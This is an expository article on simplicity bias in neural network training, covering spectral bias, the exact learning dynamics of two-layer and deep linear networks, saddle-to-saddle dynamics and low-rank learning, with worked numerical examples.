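# Simplicity bias in linear networks, shallow networks and the neural tangent kernel regime, and what carries over to transformers

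## What it means for a network to learn simple things first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training using examples. The loss measures how badly the network fits the examples, for instance by the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a short step in the direction of steepest decrease. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

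During training, networks often fit the simple structure in their data before the complex structure, a tendency usually called simplicity bias. It drew attention because of a puzzle about large networks. They have enough parameters to fit a training set whose labels are pure noise, so limited capacity can't explain why they usually find the real pattern in a real training set. If training fits the pattern before the noise, that explains at least part of why they find it.

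### Early observations

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups measured this tendency in different ways. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their networks reached their best accuracy on held-out images before they fitted the training set well, then lost some of that accuracy as they memorised the random labels. Over the same period, the share of images for which some tiny change to the pixels flips the predicted class rose steeply. This share is a rough measure of the learned function's complexity.

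In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared a network in training with a linear classifier, which weights the pixels, adds them up and applies a threshold. They measured how much information the network's predictions give about the true labels, then subtracted the information those predictions still add once the linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. In one CIFAR-10 task, this part was 80% when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, while the figure for an equally informative random classifier was 31%. The linear part did not shrink later, even when training continued until the network fitted every example. These results show that some linear classifier agrees closely with the network's predictions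 early in training, but, as the paper warns, they don't show that the network's decision boundary is a straight line at that stage.

A third measure of simplicity was frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits a second group with the same observation at about the same time, under the name "F-Principle". In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) also found the bias in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lower frequency was not always better, though.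 Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones only near the examples.

These experiments showed the order in which networks learn but did not derive it. Rahaman and colleagues did offer a partial explanation, that the size of a ReLU network's weights bounds its high-frequency content and the weights grow only gradually. But this bound only limits how early the network could learn a high frequency, and doesn't predict when it will.

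### Three claims under one name

The phrase "simplicity bias" covers at least three claims. The first is that a network fits simple components of the task before complex ones during training. The second is that, among the many weight settings that fit the data, training settles on one that computes a simple function. The third is that a network with random weights probably computes a simple function even before training. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) call the first claim "dynamical" and the other two "stationary". Here, "simplicity bias" means the dynamical kind.

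Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which one input coordinate predicted the class by a linear rule and another by a more complicated rule with three bands. Networks trained with SGD relied on the linear coordinate, even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin. This is evidence about which rule a network uses once trained. The networks may also have learned the linear rule first, but showing that would require measurements during training.

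Guillermo Valle-Perez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that untrained networks already favor simple functions. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Because this map is itself easy to describe, they used results from algorithmic information theory to argue that random weights should mostly produce functions with short descriptions. The theory gives the form such a bias would take, but it does not prove that a given map is biased.

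*Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, measures the complexity of the functions that networks compute when their weights are random. It evaluates each network on a regular grid of inputs and scores the resulting pattern by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well a compression algorithm can shorten it. ReLU networks scored low at every depth and weight size in the experiment, while the complexity of networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units rose with both. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, lowered complexity, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's internal values, made it insensitive to the size of the weights. Width made no difference. The same pattern held for GPT-2, an early language model, before any training. It produced fairly repetitive sequences of tokens, and replacing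 its activation function with tanh or sine made them less compressible. The simplicity bias of random networks therefore comes from particular components and is not a property of neural networks in general.

Teney and colleagues conclude from this that earlier work on spectral and simplicity bias did not separate the effects of architecture from those of gradient descent. The criticism is fair for experiments that varied neither, but weaker against a derivation, which starts from the training equations of a stated architecture and shows where architecture and gradient descent each enter. A single matrix and a product of two matrices can represent exactly the same linear maps if the layer between the two is wide enough. Gradient descent can still learn the parts of a map in a different order in each case, so neither the set of functions nor gradient descent alone determines the order.

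### What counts as simple

A claim about order means little until someone says what is being ordered. Four measures recur in the theory.

One measure of simplicity is rank, which applies to linear maps. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of independent pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a singular value. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero singular values, and a simple map has low rank. A second measure is frequency, where simple functions are those that vary slowly. Polynomial degree is closely related, and by that measure simple functions involve only low powers and products of few inputs. A third measure is the number of active hidden units. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, a function is simple if it can be expressed with few units. Depending on the architecture, a unit may be a hidden neuron,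 a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

The remaining measure is based on statistics of the data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tests whether networks use the means of the input features first, then their covariances, and only then statistics that involve three or more features at a time. One refinement is the leap, from *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), which depends on how many new input variables a network must discover at once to learn the target.

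These measures can disagree. The map that copies a hundred inputs to a hundred outputs is smooth and has polynomial degree one, the lowest possible for a non-constant function, but it has rank 100. The function sin(50*x*) has a high frequency, but a network with sine units needs only one of them to express it, while a ReLU network needs many units because it builds every bend from straight pieces. In random networks, Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated, so the measures often agree in practice. They also found that different activation functions produced visibly different patterns that none of the scores captured. A proof that networks learn simple things first under one measure therefore does not establish the same result for the others.

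### One linear layer already has an order

The plainest case is linear regression, a network with a single layer and no non-linearity. Suppose the inputs $x$ have mean zero, the correct output is $y = w^{*}\cdot x$, and the model computes $w\cdot x$. The loss is half the average squared error,

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x - y)^2\big],$$

and its gradient is $\Sigma\,(w - w^{*})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Theorists usually replace the separate steps of gradient descent by gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights move continuously in a training time $t$:

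$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\Sigma\,(w - w^{*}).$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a covariance matrix the eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions in the input, and each eigenvalue is the variance $v$ of the inputs along its direction. Write $e$ for the component of the error $w - w^{*}$ along one such direction. The equation then splits into separate equations, one for each direction:

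$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\,v\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(t) = e(0)\,\exp(-vt).$$

Each of these independent components is called a mode. The error of a mode falls by 99% when $\exp(-vt) = 0.01$, which gives $t = \ln(100)/v \approx 4.6/v$. This takes until $t = 4.6$ for a mode with variance 1 and $t = 46$ for a mode with variance 0.1. At $t = 4.6$, the low-variance mode still has 63% of its initial error, so stopping training then gives a model that has learned the high-variance direction much better than the other.

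Ordinary gradient descent gives nearly the same figures. A step of size 0.1 multiplies the two errors by 0.9 and 0.99, so they fall by 99% after 44 and 459 steps, respectively. Larger steps can speed this up, but a step size above $2/v$ makes the error along a direction of variance $v$ grow. The direction with the largest variance therefore limits the step size, and with it how fast the errors along the other directions can shrink.

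The target $w^{*}$ determines how much there is to learn along each direction, but only the inputs determine how fast it is learned. A direction that varies little in the data is learned slowly even if it matters a lot for the output, so a "simple" direction here is just one with high variance in the inputs. If every direction has equal variance, all modes decay at the same rate and there is no learning order. Learning in this order also doesn't make the final solution of the regression simpler, because when no variance is zero there is exactly one best fit, and training reaches it from any starting point.

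Spectral bias has the same form, with functions in place of directions. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) expands the gap between the current network and its final fit in eigenfunctions, and defines spectral bias as the low-frequency coefficients decaying faster than the high-frequency ones. When a network behaves as a fixed kernel, each coefficient again decays exponentially, at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel.

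### What a second layer changes

In regression the loss falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly. Many networks behave differently: the loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops abruptly, and flattens out again. A second layer is enough to produce this. Take one input and one output, and let the model compute $abx$ with two weights $a$ and $b$. If $s$ is the average of the product $xy$ and $v$ is the variance of $x$, gradient flow gives

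$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - abv), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - abv).$$

In a single layer, the bracket alone would drive the weight. Here it is multiplied by the other weight, so if both weights are zero, neither changes, however bad the fit. This point is not a minimum, because for positive $s$ the loss falls if $a$ and $b$ grow with the same sign, although it rises if they grow with opposite signs. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions and increases in others is called a saddle point. Training slows down near it, which shows up as a plateau in the loss curve.

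How close training comes to the saddle depends on the initialisation scale, the typical size of the random starting weights. Small weights start close to zero and take a long time to escape. In simulations of linear networks and simplified attention, Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus shortened gradually as the scale increased. With several modes, there can be a series of saddles. Training follows saddle-to-saddle dynamics when it passes near one after another, with a fast drop in loss between them. The speed of learning now also depends on the target, through $s$. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites earlier theory showing that deep linear networks first learn the modes with large singular values of the input-output correlation matrix. For two layers, there are exact solutions for each mode.

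### Lazy and rich training

The initialisation also partly determines which of two regimes a network trains in. These regimes are defined in terms of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix of inner products between the network's parameter gradients at pairs of inputs. The NTK determines how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another.

In the lazy regime, the kernel barely changes during training, so the network behaves as a linear model in its parameters, even though its output may be a complicated function of the input. It therefore learns as linear regression does, with a constant rate for each mode and no plateaus.

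In the rich regime, also called "feature learning", the internal features and the kernel both change substantially. The rates now depend on what the network has already learned, and saddle-to-saddle dynamics becomes possible.

The loss curve alone does not always show which regime a network is in. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, close to configurations in which the network acts like a narrower one with just enough units for the task. The loss fell exponentially without a plateau, as many would expect in lazy training, but the network learned the low-rank solution characteristic of the rich regime.

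## Two-layer linear networks: strong correlations are learned first

The network $abx$ has one input and one output, so it has a single mode. A two-layer linear network with many inputs and outputs has many modes, and from a suitable initialization each evolves like a separate copy of $abx$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this result in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, along with a formula for when the network learns each mode. In this setting, the simple components are those with the strongest correlation between input and output.

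### From two matrices to separate modes

The network multiplies the input vector $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the activity of the hidden layer, and multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the output, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. The loss is half the average squared error. Its gradient is linear in the error, so the data enter only through two averages, the input correlation matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^{T}]$ and the input-output correlation matrix $C = \mathbb{E}[yx^{T}]$. With the time constant set to 1, gradient flow is

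$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\,(C - W_2W_1\Sigma), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (C - W_2W_1\Sigma)\,W_1^{T}.$$

Now suppose that the inputs are whitened, that is, transformed so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. No input direction then has more variance than another, and any difference in learning speed has to come from $C$ or from the starting weights. The singular value decomposition splits $C$ into modes,

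$$C = \sum_i s_i\,\ell_i r_i^{T},$$

where $r_i$ is a pattern across the inputs, $\ell_i$ a pattern across the outputs, and the mode strength $s_i$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data.

The next step is to describe the weights in terms of these patterns. Let $a_i = W_1r_i$ be the weights that lead from input pattern $r_i$ into the hidden layer, and $b_i = W_2^{T}\ell_i$ those that lead from the hidden layer to output pattern $\ell_i$. Then

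$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = (s_i - a_i\cdot b_i)\,b_i \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}(a_i\cdot b_j)\,b_j,$$

and the equation for $b_i$ is the same with the letters exchanged. The first term makes $a_i$ and $b_i$ reinforce each other until their product equals $s_i$. The sum is interference from the other modes. It matters when modes overlap in the hidden layer, and its effect is to push them apart until they no longer do.

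Saxe and colleagues removed the interference by choosing the starting weights. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ point in the same direction in the hidden layer, and different modes have perpendicular directions, every product in the sum is zero and stays zero. Each mode then needs only two numbers, the lengths $a$ and $b$, which obey

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

These are the equations of the network $abx$ for an input of variance 1. They keep $a^2-b^2$ constant, so if the two lengths start equal (a balanced start), they remain equal. The product $u = ab$, which is the strength that the network has given the mode so far, then follows

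$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. The growth rate is proportional to $u$ itself, so a mode that starts near zero barely moves for a long time, then rises steeply, and slows again as $u$ approaches $s$. From a starting value $u_0$ the solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

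Solving for the time at which $u = s/2$ gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$.

### Two modes in numbers

If two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, both start at $u_0 = 0.001$, the strong mode is half learned at $t = 1.33$ and the weak one at $t = 3.45$. At $t = 1.33$, the weak mode is only 1.4% learned. The strong mode passes 90% at $t = 1.70$, and the weak one doesn't reach 10% until $t = 2.36$. Between those times the loss, which began at 5, falls only from 0.52 to 0.41. This is the plateau of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A network that has learned the strong mode completely and the weak one not at all is exactly at a saddle point. It can't be at a suboptimal local minimum because, as Saxe and colleagues note from earlier work, the loss has no local minima other than the global ones.

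Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but don't change the rises. A mode always takes $2.2/s$ to climb from 10% to 90%, but with $u_0 = 10^{-6}$ the two halfway points move to 2.49 and 6.91. The halfway point depends on the logarithm of the starting value as well as on the mode's strength, so a large head start can make up for weakness. If the weak mode began at 0.065 and the strong one at 0.001, the network would half-learn both at the same time. Ordering by strength therefore assumes that no weak mode has a large head start, which is reasonable for small random weights but not for a network that has already been trained on something else.

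With whitened inputs, a single layer, as in the regression example, learns all modes at the same rate. Its mode equation is $du/dt = s-u$, and if both modes start at zero, they are both half learned at $t = 0.69$. The second layer therefore causes stronger modes to be learned first.

### Frequency and target size

Whitening hides one of the commonest reasons why a network learns something late, which is that it seldom sees it. If the inputs have variance $v$ along a mode, the equation becomes $du/dt = 2u(s-vu)$. Now let each training example be one of several items, with its own input unit that is 1 for that item and 0 otherwise. An item that appears with probability $p$, and whose target has size $m$ along an output direction of its own, has $v = p$ and $s = pm$. Hence

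$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2pu\,(m-u) \quad\text{with a hidden layer}, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = p\,(m-u) \quad\text{without one}.$$

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare the two equations and trace the difference to feedback between the layers. The halfway times below follow from these equations, with the two-layer network starting from $u_0 = 0.001$ and the single layer starting from zero.

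| Probability $p$ | Target size $m$ | Single layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

When frequency drops fivefold, learning takes five times as long in both networks. A larger target does not shorten the halfway time in a single layer, but with a hidden layer it offsets most of the delay caused by low frequency. Frequency therefore affects the order of learning at any depth, while target size affects it only when there is a hidden layer.

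Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, tested the frequency part on a non-linear network with one hidden layer. The network had to compute the parity of three bits out of 32, which is whether the number of ones among them is even or odd. Separate control inputs indicated which of five sets of three bits to use. The five versions of the task appeared with unequal frequencies, the most common about 13 times as often as the rarest. The formula assumes that the network already has the five parity functions and only has to scale them, but a real network must first find the right bits. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues slowed the formula's predicted learning by a factor of 22, which they fitted on a network trained on a single version. With that one constant, the formula predicted when the network would learn each of the five versions.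 One constant was presumably enough because all five versions involved three bits and so were equally hard. Skills of unequal difficulty would probably need more than one.

### The 2013 simulation

The solution for separate modes requires carefully chosen initial weights, so Saxe and colleagues checked it against networks that started with small random weights. The networks had 32 hidden units and learned to map 32 items to their features. The items had orthogonal input patterns and 1,000 features each. To generate the features, they used a binary tree with five levels of branching and the 32 items as its leaves. Each feature's value started at the root and passed down the tree, with a probability of 0.1 of flipping on every branch, so items on neighbouring branches had similar features.

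The linear network followed the predicted sigmoids reasonably closely. Its modes lagged somewhat behind the formula because modes that start from random weights overlap in the hidden layer and first have to be pushed apart. A second network, with the S-shaped tanh function in its hidden units, produced similar curves, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent". They were right to be cautious, because a tanh unit is almost linear for small inputs, so a tanh network with small weights is nearly a linear network at the start of training. Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to become less accurate once the units leave that range. The comparison also tracked only how far the tanh network's outputs correlated with the linear modes, so it would have missed anything non-linear that the network learned.

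### Broad categories before narrow ones

The tree was meant to imitate how living things fall into nested categories. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal and plant, before finer ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the mode equation to explain why a network would do the same.

A small example adapted from theirs has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). Each item has its own input unit, and we sum the correlations over the four items instead of averaging them, which only changes the unit of time. The modes and their halfway times from $u_0 = 0.001$ are as follows.

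| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What the four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The animal-plant distinction is stronger because it helps predict the properties of all four items, whereas the distinction between canary and salmon helps with only two. The same holds in larger trees. With the tree and flip probability of the 2013 simulation, the broadest split is on average about three times as strong as a split between neighbouring leaves, and the network should learn it about three times as fast.

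As a side effect, the network temporarily makes errors that nothing in its data supports. Its output for whether a salmon can fly is the sum of the modes' contributions. The common mode adds 0.25, since one item in four flies, and the animal mode adds another 0.25, since one animal in two does. The canary-salmon mode subtracts 0.5, which brings the sum back to zero, but it is learned late, and in the meantime the output climbs to about 0.38. A single layer that starts from zero never makes this error, because all its modes grow in step and their contributions cancel throughout. Saxe and colleagues relate these temporary errors to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as that worms have bones.

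In the model, the order in which distinctions are learned depends on their strength, not their level in the hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues call the broad-to-narrow sequence an inevitable consequence of training deep networks on hierarchical data, but they also describe an exception. If categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, are so unlike each other that their similarity is negative, the middle-level distinctions can become the strongest, and the network learns them first. In earlier work, a non-linear network trained on plants and animals went from broad to narrow. It separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then the individual items.

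### The average answer comes first

The strongest mode in the example doesn't distinguish between items at all. Once the network has learned it, and nothing else, it answers every question with the average over the four items. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied this stage. The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest loss if the network ignores its input, and for squared error it is the average target. (For a language model, the analogous constant prediction is the overall frequency of each token.)

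In the example, the constant mode is learned first only because all four items grow. Without that shared property, its strength falls to 1.73, the same as that of the animal-plant mode, and the two are learned together. But most networks have biases, which are learned numbers added to a unit's input on every example. A bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra input that is always 1. This input correlates with the average target, which strengthens the constant mode. If we add hidden-layer biases that start at zero to the example without the shared property, the constant mode's strength rises from 1.73 to 3.87 and its halfway time moves forward to 0.86, while the animal-plant mode still reaches halfway at 2.15. Output-layer biases act even sooner because they affect the output directly, without passing through a small weight.

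Correlated inputs have the same effect, because the component they all share can serve as a bias. Rubruck and colleagues prove that the constant mode is the strongest when all similarities between items are positive, in both the inputs and the targets, and every item has the same total similarity to the rest. Real datasets meet the second condition only approximately. Handwritten digits come close, since one nearly constant pattern dominates the similarities between the images.

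Their experiments separated the two causes. Even without bias terms, convolutional networks, the standard non-linear design for images, first moved towards the average target on a task with eight classes of digits and hierarchical labels. Networks without bias terms skipped this stage when each class occupied its own region of a larger image, so that images of different classes no longer overlapped. People who learned a similar task over three days also favoured the average answer early on, though the experiment could not establish whether this came from the stimuli or from the learners.

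### Other starts and other inputs

The exact solution assumes squared loss, aligned and balanced starting weights, and whitened inputs. With squared loss, the data affect training only through two correlation matrices. Under most other losses, the gradient is not linear in the error, and other statistics of the data also affect training.

Later work has relaxed the conditions on the initial weights. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) summarises a series of solutions, including one by Braun and colleagues (2022), that describe training with a matrix Riccati equation, a differential equation in which the unknown matrix appears squared. This equation has a closed-form solution. The initial weights must be balanced, meaning $W_2^{T}W_2 = W_1W_1^{T}$, but they no longer have to be small or line up with the modes of the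 data. The solution therefore also covers networks that begin with some prior knowledge.

Dominé and colleagues went on to starts in which one layer outweighs the other by a fixed amount, $W_2^{T}W_2 - W_1W_1^{T} = \lambda I$. According to Nam and colleagues, the exact solutions for this case, which apply to networks with as many outputs as inputs, show that a large imbalance makes the training equations nearly linear, with only the lighter layer changing. A single aligned mode shows why. If $c$ is the constant difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$, taken as positive, then

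$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

For $c = 0$ this is the logistic equation. When $c$ is much larger than $u$, it becomes $du/dt \approx c\,(s-u)$, the equation for a single layer that learns $c$ times faster. With $c = 10$ and $u$ starting at zero, the modes of strength 3 and 1 both reach half their final values at about $t = 0.07$. The data and architecture are the same as before, but the stronger mode is no longer learned first. The imbalance between the layers has put the network in the lazy regime.

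When the inputs are not white, the modes still separate if their input patterns $r_i$ are also eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Rubruck and colleagues give the condition for this, and the items with unequal frequencies satisfy it. Otherwise the modes no longer separate. Watanabe and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an exact solution for general inputs is infeasible, so they studied a simpler case, with a single output and inputs that have high variance in one direction and equal, lower variance in all others.

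When the weights in their network start small, they first grow along the direction of the input-output correlation, which is the target direction distorted by the input variances. In one of their simulations, the high-variance direction had 21 times the variance of the others. The target lay 73 degrees from this direction, but the network first learned a direction only 9 degrees from it. The loss stayed on a plateau, then dropped sharply as this component grew. The weights then turned towards the target, and the loss fell smoothly at a rate set by the input variance along the remaining direction. The weights don't turn if the target is parallel or perpendicular to the high-variance direction, because the correlation then points in the same direction as the target.

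## Deeper linear networks: how depth and a small start produce low rank first

With more than two layers, each mode still follows its own equation, but its growth rate depends differently on its current size. Simple maps here have low rank or, in diagonal networks, few non-zero coefficients.

### One equation for any depth

A linear network with $N$ weight layers computes $\hat y = W_N\cdots W_1x$. Assume whitened inputs, squared loss and aligned starting weights, so that the modes don't interfere. Each mode then has one number per layer, $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and their product is the learned strength $u$. Gradient flow changes each number in proportion to the product of the others:

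$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = (s-u)\prod_{k\neq j}a_k .$$

If all the numbers start at the same value $a$, they stay equal. Then $u = a^N$ and $da/dt = a^{N-1}(s-u)$, and the chain rule gives $du/dt = N a^{2N-2}(s-u)$. In terms of $u$ alone,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = N\,u^{\,2-2/N}\,(s-u).$$

For $N=1$ this is the equation of a single layer, and for $N=2$ it is the logistic equation. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version that assumes only balanced layers and a smooth loss, without whitened inputs or aligned weights. The factor $N u^{2-2/N}$ stays the same, and the component of the negative loss gradient along the mode replaces $s-u$. In this general case, the modes can rotate during training.

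The following figures come from solving the equation for two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, that both start at $u_0 = 0.000001$.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mode reaches half strength | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| Weak mode reaches half strength | 6.9 | 99.1 |
| Plateau (strong mode at 90% to weak mode at 10%) | 3.0 | 64.6 |
| Weak mode's rise from 10% to 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The third layer widens the gap between the halfway times from 4.4 to 66 units. Most of this is a general slowdown, since the ratio of the two times only rises from 2.8 to 3.0. But the modes also become much more separate. By the time the strong mode reaches 90%, the weak mode has grown 300-fold in the two-layer network but only 3.4-fold in the three-layer one. The plateau lasts about as long as the rise that ends it in the two-layer network, and 32 times as long as that rise in the three-layer one.

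With two layers, a tiny mode grows at a fixed percentage rate, so the weak mode grows exponentially while the strong one is still rising. With three or more layers, the percentage rate shrinks with the mode's size. Tiny modes therefore barely grow, and the first to become large nearly reaches its final size before the others have changed much. If each layer's weight for the mode starts at $a_0$, the mode takes roughly $1/\big((N-2)\,s\,a_0^{N-2}\big)$ to become large, whereas with two layers this time grows only logarithmically in $1/a_0$.

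Depth also makes the learning order more sensitive to unequal starts, as long as the modes stay separate. For the weak mode to reach half strength at the same time as the strong one, it would have to start about 6,900 times as large in the two-layer network but only 25 times as large in the three-layer network, a factor of about 3 in each weight.

### How small the start must be

The weights of a real network start at some finite size, so the question is how small they must be for the modes to rise one at a time. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, called learning incremental if the stronger of two modes is nearly complete before the weaker has made much progress. They then bounded the largest start that allows this. If "nearly complete" means 90% and "not much" means 10%, the balanced equation gives these limits on $u_0$:

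| Mode strengths | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 and 1 | $4\times10^{-21}$ | $9\times10^{-5}$ |

As the two strengths approach each other, the limit shrinks exponentially for two layers but only polynomially for three or more. Gissin and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is possible in shallow models but hard to see in practice. In the second row of the table, for example, a two-layer network would need starting weights of about $6\times10^{-11}$ to separate modes that differ by 10%, while a three-layer network can do it with 0.045, which is an ordinary size.

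Adding layers beyond the third brings little further gain. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) studied how much of the weaker modes remains in the solution when a rank-one matrix already fits the data. With two layers and an initialization of size $\alpha$, they estimate that this leftover is at least of order $\alpha^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest mode strengths. With three or more layers, they prove that it is at most of order $\alpha$, under extra regularity assumptions and for weights that start as multiples of the identity matrix. Going from three layers to ten does not improve that order.

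### Rank zero, rank one, rank two

A network with tiny weights computes almost the zero map, which has rank 0. Its output hardly affects the error, so the gradient depends only on the data. In a two-layer network, the weights then grow exponentially in every direction that reduces the loss, and fastest in the direction of the strongest mode. Li and colleagues compare this to power iteration, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. After a while the strongest direction dominates, and the product of the weight matrices has rank close to 1.

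This direction stops growing once it fits its share of the data. The other directions are still near zero, where they receive little gradient, so training slows down near a saddle point where the network's map has rank 1. The strongest direction in the remaining error grows next and takes the network to a saddle of rank 2, and so on.

Li and colleagues turned this description into an explicit algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. It begins with the zero matrix, finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, adds a small component along it, and runs gradient descent with the rank limited to 1. If the result is not a global minimum, the algorithm raises the limit to 2, adds the next direction, and continues. "Greedy" means that it picks the best next direction at each stage without considering later stages. One test used gradient descent to recover a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from 30%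 of its entries. The smaller the starting weights, the closer gradient descent's path came to that of the greedy algorithm.

### What the theorems cover

When the starting weights are aligned, the modes evolve independently and the whole sequence follows from the equation. Gissin and colleagues credit *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) with showing that a deep linear network learns its singular values one at a time in the limit where the starting weights approach zero.

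For general starting weights, researchers have proved the first phase and mostly conjectured the rest. Li and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, a two-layer factorisation follows the greedy algorithm through its first phase if one direction is strictly the strongest. For later phases, they assume that training approaches each saddle with some component along the best escape direction, which they expect to hold in general but did not prove.

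Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed networks of any depth without requiring the layers to be balanced. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution and shrank them towards zero while keeping the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) fixed. Training then leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one unit per layer, and arrives at a saddle of rank 1. Random weights let the modes mix, so in this limit the path follows the strongest mode even if a weaker one has a head start. The theorem holds with probability 1 for up to three layers. For deeper networks they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

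Their saddle-to-saddle conjecture is that training continues in the same way, through saddles of increasing rank, until it reaches a global minimum. They name two obstacles to a proof. First, random initial weights are unlikely to lie in a bad direction from the origin, but training might still approach the next saddle from one. Second, with three or more layers, the rank-1 saddle has a different shape from the one at the origin. The loss there curves upwards in some directions and is flat to second order along the escape routes.

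In September 2025, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* still described saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. A year later, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) solved a two-layer case with whitened inputs in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. One layer starts at zero and the other has random perpendicular columns of equal, small length, so the weights need not line up with the data in advance. The network's singular directions first turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its initial value. The duration of this "silent alignment" does not depend on the starting scale. The singular values rise only later, strongest first, at times that grow with the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, as in the logistic formula.

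Martin and colleagues also let the number of modes grow with the size of the network, with strengths that fill a continuous range. The steps in the loss then merge into a smooth decline. So after the initial plateau, during which its directions align, a large network can learn its modes strictly in order of strength without plateauing again.

### Diagonal networks: coefficients switch on, and off again

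The whole sequence has an exact description for two-layer diagonal linear networks, even when the inputs are correlated. Such a network has a single output and gives each input its own pair of weights, so it is linear regression in which the coefficient of input $i$ is the product $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. According to the summary of earlier work in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), small initial weights lead diagonal networks to solutions with few non-zero coefficients and fully connected networks to solutions of low rank.

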